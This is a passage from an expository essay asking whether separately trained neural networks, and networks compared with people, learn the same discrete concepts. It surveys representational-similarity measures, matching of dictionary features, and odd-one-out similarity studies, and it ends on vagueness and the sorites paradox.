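Engels and colleagues' definition gives a way to decide whether a feature is one concept or several, by splitting any feature whose parts are independent. Day and hour, for example, are two concepts if knowing the day tells us nothing about the hour. But real quantities are rarely fully independent. Latitude and longitude aren't independent for places in the mainland United States, because anywhere as far south as Miami must be in Florida or Texas. Engels and colleagues had to replace the strict definition with a measure of degree, and they acknowledge that the result may be subjective.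 If someone sets a threshold to turn those degrees into a list of concepts, moving the threshold can change how many are on the list.

The best evidence for a natural division comes from the time-of-day experiment, in which Gupta and colleagues found that 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays. Llama seems to represent the day and the hour as separate concepts, much as people do. Because a week is one continuous stretch of time, Llama could have placed Monday evening between Monday morning and Tuesday morning on a single ring. But the researchers chose these two concepts in advance, as they did nearly all the others in these studies. To show that a definite list of concepts exists, a method that isn't told which concepts to look for would have to keep finding the same manifolds when its settings change.

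Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of dictionary for the same model. The individual entries matched poorly, but the shape of any particular manifold was very similar across dictionaries. The shapes may therefore be more real than the entries, at least for the concepts that people already had in mind.

Even a stable list of manifolds might not settle the matter for everyday categories. "Warm" and "green" are regions of a manifold, so a person and a model could share exactly the same concept of "temperature" and still have slightly different concepts of "warm". "Tree" could be an item on the list, as Wentworth's claim requires, or a region of a larger manifold that includes shrubs, in which case its boundary could lie almost anywhere. Researchers could help settle which it is by steering a model from "shrub" to "tree" at an early layer, using descriptions of the plants instead of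 their names. With names, a sudden jump might only reflect that English has two words.

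## Do separately trained models learn the same units?

A list of concepts that fits only one model would be weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Some researchers compare the geometry of separately trained networks, checking whether they place the same things close together. Others compare units, checking whether each neuron or dictionary entry in one network has a counterpart in the other. Two networks can have the same geometry but different units, just as two maps of a city can show the same distances but divide it into different districts.

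### Counting shared neighbours

We can't compare two networks' activations number by number, because the fortieth number in one has no special connection to the fortieth in the other. But we can compare which things each network treats as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, do this with a measure called mutual nearest neighbours:

1. Give both networks the same n items.
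2. For each item, list the k other items with the most similar representations in the first network, then do the same for the second network.
3. Count the items that appear on both lists and divide by k.
4. Average the results over all n items.

Suppose we compare the three nearest neighbours of an oak in two networks, so k is 3. If one network's list is a pine, a palm and a shrub, and the other's is a pine, a shrub and a lamp post, the lists share two items and the oak scores 2/3. Networks with identical lists score 1, while unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of items, because each neighbour on one list has that chance of appearing on the other.

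The score stays the same if we rotate or enlarge one network's whole representation. It also ignores distances, so the tenth neighbour counts as much as the first even if it is much further away.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", by Huh and colleagues, argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

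Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using each photograph's ten nearest neighbours. Models that did well on many tasks resembled one another, while weaker models varied more. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. This means that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 for unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain. More detailed captions raised the score, so it may be low partly because captions leave out much of what an image shows.

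"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts convergence partly because fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few. This is plausible, but a smaller set of possible representations is not necessarily discrete. A narrower range of cut-offs for "tall", for example, is still continuous.

They also give a mathematical argument, based on an idealised world in which images and text both record every event without losing information. Some networks learn by predicting which observations occur close together. In the idealised world, such a network should represent observations a and b by vectors whose dot product is, up to a constant,

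log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If dogs and leads each appear in 1 per cent of scenes and appear together in 0.5 per cent, the value is log 50, or about 3.9. The probabilities are the same for images and text, so networks trained on either should arrive at the same dot products.

Even in this ideal case, the networks would share only their geometry. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the dot products don't determine which directions stand for separate concepts. According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), methods that compare geometry typically allow for rotations, whereas dictionary methods assume that only a few concepts are active at once. That assumption lets a dictionary prefer some directions to others.

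### How much of the similarity is chance?

Larger networks can score as more similar even when they are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. The first is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares the similarity of every pair of items in one network with the similarity of the same pair in the other. For unrelated networks, CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of items. In the paper's comparisons, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

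The other reason is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 32-layer network with a 24-layer one gives 768 chances to find a good match by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer went with the right images, then repeated the entire search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and took as a threshold τ the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled searches exceeded. The corrected score is

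(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. If s is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, for example, the corrected score is 0.14. Murphy and colleagues in 2024 and Chun and colleagues in 2025 had already proposed corrections to CKA, but the shuffling method works for any measure and also allows for the search through layers.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the original procedure. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A comparison of video models with language models gave the same pattern. The language models came from older families, such as BLOOM and the first LLaMA, so the result may not hold for current ones.

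Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. This leaves largely open whether networks share the same clusters, because a gap between clusters is a distance. A list of ten neighbours has ten entries whether they form a tight clump or are spread out evenly, so neighbour lists may hint at clusters but can't show that two networks have equally wide gaps in the same places.

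*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also says that the link between ability and similarity appears only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap, and that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging towards. Huh and colleagues had chosen the neighbour measure partly because CKA showed only a very weak trend. Their preference was sensible, since it may not matter exactly how similar a network's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. But the evidence for convergence therefore depends heavily on one family of measures.

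Comparing neighbours also misses some differences in meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose a network has an internal state that occurs when it sees a cow and sometimes when it sees a bison. The state could stand for "cow", in which case responding to a bison is a mistake, or for "cow or bison", in which case it isn't. Statistical similarity to another network's states doesn't show which meaning is right.

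### Translating without matching examples

To compute neighbour scores, we need to know which caption goes with which image. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested whether the matches can be found from geometry alone. They worked with text embeddings, which are like word embeddings but represent whole passages. For each pair of embedding models, they trained a translator between the two models' embeddings, using a million passages for each model with none in common.

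The translator converts each model's embeddings into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. Its training rewards translations that another network cannot distinguish from real embeddings. It also requires that an embedding translated into the other model's space and back return to where it started, and that passages that were similar before translation remain similar afterwards. When the researchers removed any one of these requirements for one pair of models, the translator stopped working.

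The translator was tested on embeddings of new passages, and a translation counted as a success if it was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others. For models built on different underlying networks, it succeeded between 82 and 100 per cent of the time. It did as well or better for models built on the same underlying network, but their embeddings were already so compatible that they could be matched almost perfectly without translation.

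This accuracy is more informative than the cosine similarities the paper also reports. For one pair of models, the translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the correct embeddings, and 93 per cent were matched correctly. A simpler method achieved a similarity of 0.85 but matched almost none correctly.

Jha and colleagues' success in translating between models' embeddings without matching examples is strong evidence that the embeddings share a geometry. Such translation is possible only if the two sets of embeddings have the same irregular shape. If each set formed a perfectly even circle, we could rotate one onto the other in many ways and never know which was right. But a lopsided cloud with no clusters would also allow translation, so the result doesn't show that the models divide their embeddings into the same concepts.

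The translator, trained on Wikipedia passages and questions, was also less accurate on unfamiliar text. On medical records, its accuracy for models with different underlying networks fell to between 1 and 60 per cent, which is still far better than guessing, which would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts.

### Matching neurons

Comparing units is stricter, since each unit in one network needs its own match in the other. In an early attempt, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers with the same design on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights. All four were almost equally accurate. The researchers then showed the networks the same images and matched neurons whose activations rose and fell together.

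In two networks trained on identical data, 17 per cent of the first-layer neurons in one had no counterpart in the other with a correlation above 0.5. The figure was 37 per cent in the second layer, 63 in the third, 92 in the fourth and 75 in the fifth.

Some neurons without a good one-to-one match still carried the same information in combination. Li and colleagues could predict each first-layer neuron in one network fairly well from an average of 4.7 neurons in the other, and each second-layer neuron from an average of 2.5. They suggest that one network might use six neurons to cover the ways faces vary, while another might use five. A one-to-one matching would then leave one of the six without a partner, though both networks represent faces. Predictions for the later layers were poor, and the researchers could not tell whether the networks really differed or the method was inadequate.

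Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta Neurons" that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. The existence of these neurons does not show how much of each network they account for.

### Matching dictionary entries

Neurons may be the wrong units, since one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. If networks have a definite list of features, the dictionary entries that sparse autoencoders learn should match better. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this under conditions very favourable to a match. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights.

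The entries of the two dictionaries were paired one to one to maximize average similarity. An entry counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. In dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for the small model Pythia 160M, 42 per cent of entries were shared. In dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were.

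One unmatched entry responded to definite articles and other common words in legal text, and its description predicted its activity well, so the unmatched entries were not all noise. That entry's closest available partner responded mainly to punctuation. A shared entry responded to adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes" in both dictionaries.

Across nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in any one appeared in none of the other eight. If every entry had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in each of the others, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight, so evidently some entries recur often while others hardly ever do. The similarity scores also fell into a high group and a low group, which suggests a stable core of features plus many that depend on chance.

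This core is some of the better evidence for separate units, but its size depends on the method. Dictionaries overlapped less when they were larger or allowed more entries to be active at once, and more when they were trained for longer. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and a different training method, found that more than 90 per cent of entries were shared.

Comparing different models is harder still, because an entry's direction in one model's space has no meaning in another's. Researchers have to compare when entries are active instead, much as Li and colleagues did with neurons. The results from Pythia and Llama give a baseline for these comparisons. If two dictionaries for the same model share only 42 per cent of their entries, we can't attribute a similar figure for two different models to differences between the models.

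High overlap can also be misleading. In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues found good matches between features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose later learned that the dictionaries containing those features had all been initialised with the same random seed, and they think this probably contributed to the good matches.

### One circle cut in two ways

Dictionaries may fail to match because they divide a continuous shape in different places. Suppose two networks are given 84 colours, evenly spaced around the hue circle, and both arrange them in a perfect circle. In both networks, each colour's ten nearest neighbours are the five on either side, so the networks score 1 for mutual nearest neighbours.

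Now suppose that one network's dictionary divides the circle into seven equal pieces of twelve colours each, and the other's divides it into twelve equal pieces of seven. If we match the pieces one to one, at least five of the smaller ones have no partner. At best, a matched small piece lies entirely within a large one, and the two share 7 of the 12 colours they cover between them, or 58 per cent. If we required an overlap of 70 per cent, no pieces would match.

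A looser standard would accept some of these pairs. When a small piece lies within a large one, their correlation is 0.74, above the 0.5 threshold that Li and colleagues used for neurons. But two dictionaries can fail that test even if both have seven pieces. If one set of cuts falls halfway between the other, each piece shares half its colours with each of two pieces in the other dictionary, and the correlation is only 0.42. Comparing directions instead of correlations could make the large and small pieces look almost identical, because the middle of every large piece is within 15 degrees of the middle of some small one.

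In this example, both networks represent hue as the same circle. The circle has no divisions, so this agreement doesn't show that the networks have separate concepts of red and orange. Nor do they have different concepts just because the dictionaries' pieces fail to match. "Hue" could be a single item on a shared list, with the cuts coming only from the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose suggest that something like this might explain part of their result, if different seeds cause dictionaries to divide features that are not straight lines in different ways.

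Matching units would be better evidence of shared categories if they still matched when the dictionaries divided the circle into a different number of pieces. A real gap in the circle would make this more likely, because dictionaries of different sizes would all tend to place a boundary there.

### Do models agree because people made their data?

If separately trained models do share units, they might do so because people made their training data. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they build cameras to record the light that human eyes can see, so photographs and text both reflect human interests. Network designers also often want their networks to do what humans do, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this could push the networks towards human-like representations.

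The agreement between vision and language models partly answers this objection. Some of the vision models learned from images without captions or labels, so they could not have copied the categories in human language. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also defends a shared semantic structure across kinds of data, though it rejects the Platonic explanation for it. But people took the photographs and chose what to mention in the captions, so the two kinds of data are not independent.

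Translation gives weaker support when the models were trained on different kinds of data. Jha and colleagues translated to and from CLIP, a model trained on both images and captions. Depending on the other model, they found the right match 0 to 35 per cent of the time when translating into CLIP and 0 to 72 per cent when translating out of it. The test used text, which CLIP had partly learned from, so it was only a limited test of translation across kinds of data.

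Colour provides a cleaner comparison. Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of colours occurred together in 300,000 pairs of nearby pixels from small photographs. They then arranged the colours so that those found together more often than chance were close to each other. They made similar arrangements from two language models' representations of sentences about 20 colour words. All the arrangements roughly resembled the space of colours as people perceive them. No one labelled the pixels, so human colour words can't explain the arrangement made from them. However, people took the photographs with cameras designed for human eyes. The shared result is also a continuous space, without boundaries between colours such as red and orange.

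Computer-generated images depend less directly on human choices than photographs do, although people still wrote the programs that made them. Many of the 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared had learned from such images instead of photographs. But they grouped the models by ability, not by training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether a good model trained only on computer-generated images would agree with one trained on photographs.

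Brains learn from their surroundings without anyone collecting photographs for them. Both brains and image networks develop units that respond to edges at particular angles, which is probably the best example of a shared unit that doesn't depend on human-made data. But edges can lie at any angle, so two systems could divide the angles differently, as the two dictionaries did with hue. Edge detectors are also very simple, so finding them in both brains and networks is weak evidence that the two share a concept like "tree".

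A stronger test would compare both units and neighbours in two capable networks, one of them trained on data that people neither selected nor described. Until someone runs this test, shared human data could still explain much of the convergence. If it does, language models trained on similar text might continue to agree with one another, but we would have less reason to expect a model trained mainly on protein structures to agree with them.

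## Do models and people sort things into the same categories?

Models usually group the same things together as people do, but they agree with people less about which members of a category are typical. Some vision models also do little better than chance at matching people's judgments of which categories resemble each other. These findings come from direct comparisons using word lists from old psychology experiments and photographs that people have judged for similarity.

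### Fruit and furniture

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, collected 1,049 items from the classic studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, then examined how more than 40 language models represent them. They looked at static embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to words before it processes any context, and contextual embeddings, which come from a later layer after the model has read a short sentence such as "This is a robin." They needed access to these vectors, so they could test only open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

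They sorted the items with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters and tries to keep each point close to the centre of its cluster. They used as many clusters as there were human categories and compared the results with the human lists using adjusted mutual information. This score is 1 if two ways of sorting are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance. In each model's best layer, it averaged about 0.55. With ten equally large categories and evenly spread errors, this would mean that roughly three quarters of the items were in the right cluster.

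A model does not have to be large to match human categories. BERT, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, and Word2Vec, an older program that learns a single vector for each word, did about as well as many modern models at their best. Separating fruit from furniture may require little more than noticing which words appear in similar sentences. Shani and colleagues tested 57 saved versions of the model OLMo-7B from different points in its training and found that most of the agreement appeared early. Similarly, the network that Saxe and colleagues analysed learned broad distinctions first.

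The exact scores are uncertain. The main text gives an average of about 0.45 for static embeddings, but an appendix table gives scores between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT and below 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B. The table also lists negative values for a measure that cannot be negative, so two of its columns may be swapped, though correcting this would not eliminate the difference.

This experiment mainly tests the clustered-instances sense of discreteness. K-means would divide even a continuum into clusters, so agreement with human categories shows that fruits tend to lie near other fruits, but not that there is a gap around them. Shani and colleagues also computed silhouette scores, which compare distances within clusters to distances between them, and found them generally reasonable but variable. The test items make gaps more likely, because Rosch's categories include fruit, weapons and birds, and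 few things lie between a fruit and a weapon. McCloskey and Glucksberg included doubtful items such as bookends, but the agreement score requires one correct category for each item, so it cannot show whether a model treats bookends as a borderline case.

An older experiment gave the models less help. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, trained a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question about phrases, such as whether a phrase named a particular thing, like a person, a date or an organisation. The classifier had 32 hidden classes, and its probability of answering "yes" to a representation x was

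σ(log Σ exp(wᵢ · x)),

where wᵢ is the list of weights for class i and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A strong response from any one class is enough for a "yes", and nobody told the classifier what each class should contain. Michael and colleagues then looked at which phrases ended up together.

Some of the classes were familiar. With representations from ELMo, an early language model, the classifier put people in their own class, but with BERT's representations, it grouped them with countries and nationalities. With both models, it grouped numbers up to about seven with words like "first" and "second" and separated them from larger numbers, a grouping that makes sense but that few people would have thought of.

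The classes look sharp partly because the training rewarded sharpness. When Michael and colleagues rewarded the classifier only for using many classes, it spread its probability across about 31 of the 32 classes for a typical name in BERT. When they also rewarded it for choosing one class confidently, that number fell to 1.1. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about which things BERT represents as similar, but very little about whether its categories have sharp boundaries.

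### Typical birds

A model could put robins and penguins in the same cluster without representing robins as more typical birds. To test whether models capture typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the similarity between each item's embedding and that of its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared the order of these similarities with the order of people's typicality ratings. On the largest of the three sets of ratings, the correlation for static embeddings was 0.35 for Word2Vec, 0.28 for BERT and 0.16 for Llama 3.1 70B. In the layer where BERT's clusters best matched human categories, its correlation fell to 0.15.

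Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure. "Boundaries" is too strong a word for what they tested, since a model can separate most birds from most weapons without placing the boundary of "bird" where people do. The weak correlations may also reflect how they measured typicality. The similarity between "robin" and "bird" depends on everything that affects how people use the two words, and a model may encode much about robins that this single number leaves out.

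Models do better at some related questions when researchers ask them directly. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) covers 64 statements about categories and their features. For each statement, models estimated how likely a member of the category was to have the feature, and how likely something with the feature was to belong to the category. Individual models' answers correlated with people's at between 0.38 and 0.85 on the first question and between 0.34 and 0.77 on the second. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, reached 0.78 on the first and 0.77 on the second.

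These questions are about features rather than typical members. But Rosch and Mervis found that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with other members, so a model that can estimate how common and how distinctive each feature is has most of the information required to rate typicality.

However, models do not always agree with people when asked for their judgments. *Hey, guess what* (2026) compares people's and models' judgments of which everyday events are typical. Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 for both typical and atypical events, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Events may be harder than birds because people's expectations depend so much on the situation.

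### Do models compress more than people?

Shani and colleagues also compared how human categories and the models' clusters balance simplicity against detail. They had nothing specific for the categories to predict, as the information bottleneck requires, so they used the spread of each category instead, and scored a set of categories by

I(X; C) + β × D.

Shani and colleagues score a set of categories by I(X; C) + βD, where a lower score counts as a better balance. I(X; C) is the number of bits that a category preserves about an item, and here it depends only on the sizes of the categories. D is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category. With β set to 1, the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less compact categories that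 are more useful for flexible reasoning.

The comparison favours the models from the start, because D measures distances between embeddings and k-means groups items to keep those distances small. Suppose a model places four animals on a line according to where they live: a tuna at 0, a whale at 1, a bat at 4 and a robin at 5. K-means groups the tuna with the whale and the bat with the robin. Each item's category provides one bit and D is 0.25, so the score is 1.25. A person might group the whale with the bat, because both are mammals, and the tuna with the robin. Each item's category still provides one bit, but D is 4.25, so the score is 5.25.

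The person's grouping looks inefficient only because the line ignores what mammals have in common. If we measured distances in a space built from human similarity judgments, the human categories would probably do much better. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people and models judge similarity differently than it is that people compress less. The score also had no clear connection with a model's ability. Among 13 models, its correlation with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.20, which could easily be chance.

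### The odd-one-out task

Another approach avoids category names. In the odd-one-out task, people see three objects and decide which two are most similar. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who pairs the suit with the car, because people make both, leaves the flamingo as the odd one out.

The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which people might pair if the third object is a table, since both are food. If wine replaces the table, they might pair the milk with the wine instead. The 1,854 objects in the standard collection can form about 1.06 billion triplets. Researchers have gathered 4.7 million answers from more than 12,000 people, less than half a per cent of the possible total, and used them to build a model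 that predicts the rest.

The model gives each object a weight on each of several dimensions and measures the similarity of two objects by the dot product of their weights. The probability that people will pair objects a and b out of a triplet is then

exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)),

where S_ab is the similarity of a and b. Suppose there are only two dimensions, "food" and "drink". Milk and wine have a weight of 1 on both, a tomato has 1 on "food" and 0 on "drink", and a table has 0 on both. The similarity of tomato and milk is 1. With a table as the third object, the other two similarities are 0, so people pair the tomato with the milk 58 per cent of the time. With wine as the third object, milk and wine have a similarity of 2, and the chance of pairing tomato with milk falls to 21 per cent.

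These weights can take any value from 0 upwards, and the model contains no categories. A tomato can score as more food-like than a candle without any cutoff for what counts as food. Good predictions on this task therefore show that two systems represent the same things as similar, but they cannot show that either system divides objects into categories, let alone that both use the same boundaries.

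### What counts as similar?

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used the odd-one-out task to find out what makes objects similar for people and for a network. Their main network was VGG-16, an image classifier trained on photographs with category labels. They gave it 24,102 photographs, 13 for each of the 1,854 objects, and calculated its choices for 20 million triplets from the dot products between its activations. They then fitted one set of dimensions to the network's choices and another to the 4.7 million human choices.

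The procedure found 70 reproducible dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Two experts judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, such as "round" or "green", mainly about meaning, such as "related to food", or a mixture. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias.

Many of the network's dimensions seemed easy to interpret. When the researchers generated new images to score as highly as possible on a dimension, the images usually fitted the label people had given it. But a direct comparison showed that the network's dimensions only approximated the human ones and were less consistent than we would expect if each stood for a single property. Someone who looked only at the highest-scoring images would therefore overestimate how much the network had in common with people.

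A reproducible list of dimensions is some evidence for separate concepts, because it suggests that similarity judgments come from a limited number of distinct properties. But the list depends partly on Mahner and colleagues' method. Different sets of dimensions can give the same dot products, so the method selects one set by requiring that no weight be negative and that each object have few large weights. As with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, a different requirement could produce a different list.

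The visual bias probably comes from learning from pictures, because language models can predict some of the same human choices without seeing the objects. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used language models' representations to predict people's odd-one-out choices among photographs. The predictions matched people's choices less often than people agreed with each other, which was about 68 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

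### Three levels of similarity

The standard collection mostly compares very different objects, so a model's overall score doesn't reveal whether it also matches people on finer distinctions. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested three kinds of triplet separately, using new judgments from 473 people:

- *Coarse* triplets show three different categories, such as a dog, a fish and a teapot.
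- *Fine* triplets show three images from the same category, such as three dogs.
- *Class-boundary* triplets show two images from one class and one from another, such as two beagles and a teapot.

Five people judged each triplet, and a model scored a point whenever it made the same choice as the majority. The human figure in the table is how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four.

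| Kind of triplet | People | Models before retraining | Models after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 62% | 36% to 57% | 66% to 69% |
| Fine | 66% | 46% to 63% | 59% to 63% |
| Class-boundary | 89% | 70% to 94% | up to 93% |

Models and people agree best on class-boundary triplets, which are also the ones where people agree best with one another. The task in these triplets is to recognise, for example, that two beagles have more in common with each other than with a teapot. Despite the name, they don't test borderline cases, such as whether an unusual animal is a dog. The top-scoring model was a classifier trained on ImageNet, the labelled collection that supplied the photographs and classes for the test, so its training had already covered this distinction. SigLIP, which was trained on images and their captions instead, scored 82 per cent.

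Classifiers trained on labels did worst on coarse triplets. One of them matched people only 36 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Neural collapse may explain why the same kind of network does well on one test and badly on the other. A collapsed network can easily tell beagles from teapots, but its classes are all equally far apart, so it no longer represents a beagle as more like a fish than like a teapot.

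The poor results on coarse triplets seem to conflict with Shani and colleagues' finding that language models got broad categories right, but the two groups of researchers used different models and asked different questions. Writers describe lizards and dogs in similar terms, so a language model can easily learn that both are animals. In a photograph, a lizard may look more like a leaf than like a dog. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that one vision model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background.

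The difference remains in newer models that handle both language and images. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision models on the three kinds of triplet, or slightly better. Models can be more human-like in naming. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) found that two open models, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and Molmo 7B-D, preferred basic-level names such as "dog" over broader or narrower ones. Their preferences also followed the human pattern in which experts use narrower names. Sawyer and colleagues think the models learned these habits from human data. If so, a preference for the word "dog" reflects how people write captions, and a model could acquire it whatever its own representations looked like.

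### Retraining models to match people

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried to bring vision models' similarities closer to people's similarity judgements. A large version of SigLIP initially matched people on 44 per cent of triplets in the standard collection. They kept the network fixed and learned only a linear map that stretches, rotates and shifts its representations. This raised the match to 62 per cent, close to the 67 per cent agreement between people. They trained the map on estimates of how people's choices would divide among the three options, so the map also reflects which triplets people find ambiguous.

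The adjusted SigLIP then served as a teacher for other networks. The researchers sorted more than a million photographs into clusters using the similarities the teacher computed, and built ten million triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher assigned a probability to each possible choice, and the other networks learned to reproduce these probabilities. A penalty kept their weights close to the original values to preserve what they had already learned.

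The retrained networks matched people on 59 to 63 per cent of triplets in the standard collection, up from 35 to 51 per cent before retraining. A control experiment shows that much of this gain came from the human judgments. When Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained the networks with a teacher that had not been adjusted to those judgments, the networks reached only 46 to 50 per cent. The retrained networks also became more like one another, and their representations of lizards moved closer to those of other animals.

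On coarse triplets, the retrained networks scored above the human figure. A network that has learned what most people choose can match the majority more often than a single person does, because one person's choices include quirks and mistakes. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the networks are better than people at judging similarity.

The success of the linear map suggests that SigLIP already represented much of what people use to compare objects, but gave it less weight. This favors the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a model and a person could share the same properties and differ only in how much each one matters. But weights can vary continuously, and different weights can produce different categories. If a model gives slightly more weight to habitat and slightly less to ancestry, whales move slightly closer to fish. Networks that represent the same properties could therefore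 still have categories that vary continuously.

Retraining also helped with other tasks, improving performance in 32 of 40 comparisons where networks learned new classes from one labelled image per class. If human-like similarities are useful for more than imitating people, other minds would also have a reason to develop them. But people chose the test classes, such as kinds of pets, birds and flowers, so similarities learned from people would probably help on these tests even if they had no wider advantage.

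The experiment also gives some evidence about graded judgments. People take longer over triplets they find difficult. Before retraining, the models' uncertainty about coarse triplets was almost unrelated to people's response times, but afterwards the correlation was about 0.5. This does not show that models and people have the same borderline cases, because people can hesitate over which of three animals is the odd one out without doubting what any of them is.

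### The same choices for different reasons

A person and a model could pick the same odd one out in every triplet of a test set and still be using different concepts. Given a robin, a sparrow and an ostrich, a person may pick the ostrich because it cannot fly, while a model picks it because it is large. If the sparrow is replaced with a kiwi, which is small but flightless, the person should pick the robin, while the model should still pick the ostrich.

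Using several tasks makes such differences easier to find. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compares similarities between concepts derived from feature lists, odd-one-out choices and direct ratings of pairs. It argues that people's answers reveal much the same structure across tasks, while a language model's structure depends more on the task. Similarities derived from the model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in similarities derived from people's odd-one-out choices, but only 69 per cent of the variation in people's direct ratings. These are high figures for a model of that time, and newer models may be more consistent. The method is still useful, because a model that merely imitates human answers on one task will not necessarily be consistent on another.

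These comparisons are too coarse to test whether concepts are separate. If two people sorted the 552 items in Rosch's 1975 lists and disagreed about only two, perhaps because one had a slightly broader concept of furniture, the adjusted mutual information between their answers would be about 0.99. The models in Shani and colleagues' study scored about 0.55 against a single human standard, so a model's concept of furniture could differ from a person's far more than two people's concepts differ from each other, without the difference being clear from the score. A better test would focus on cases like the bison, which similar concepts classify differently.

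## What follows when people and models disagree at category boundaries?

Suppose a farmer asks a model to count the cows in a photograph, and the model counts one animal too many. The word "cow" may not have been enough for the model to identify the farmer's concept, so it used one that also covers bison. Or the model might have the same concept as the farmer and disagree only about a hard case, such as the calf of a cow and a bison, where the concept doesn't determine whether the animal is a cow.

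If concepts were separate, a few examples would be enough to show that the farmer means "cow", because the model would have no similar concept to confuse it with. But the calf would be just as hard to classify, because a separate concept can still have borderline cases, as "bald" does.

We can't always tell these ambiguities apart. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity. The two meanings of "bat", an animal and a piece of sports equipment, are unrelated, whereas the possible precise meanings of "tall", such as "taller than 185 centimetres" and "taller than 186 centimetres", are very close together. If each precise meaning is a separate concept, the concepts form a continuum, and every disagreement about a borderline case is also a disagreement about which concept someone is using. Claim 1b therefore works for "tall" only if we count it as one concept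 with a soft boundary, and whether we should depends on what vagueness is.

### The paradox of the heap

Philosophers usually approach vagueness through the sorites paradox. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and if a number of grains doesn't make a heap, adding one more won't either. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes several ways to avoid this conclusion, and they have different implications for what two users of a vague word share.

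*Epistemicism* holds that "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. Perhaps 4,317 grains don't make a heap and 4,318 do. According to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but the connection is too complicated for anyone to work out. He also argues that we can't find the boundary by looking, because we know that something is blue only if things of a very slightly different colour are blue too. Near the boundary this condition fails, so a correct answer there is a lucky guess rather than knowledge.

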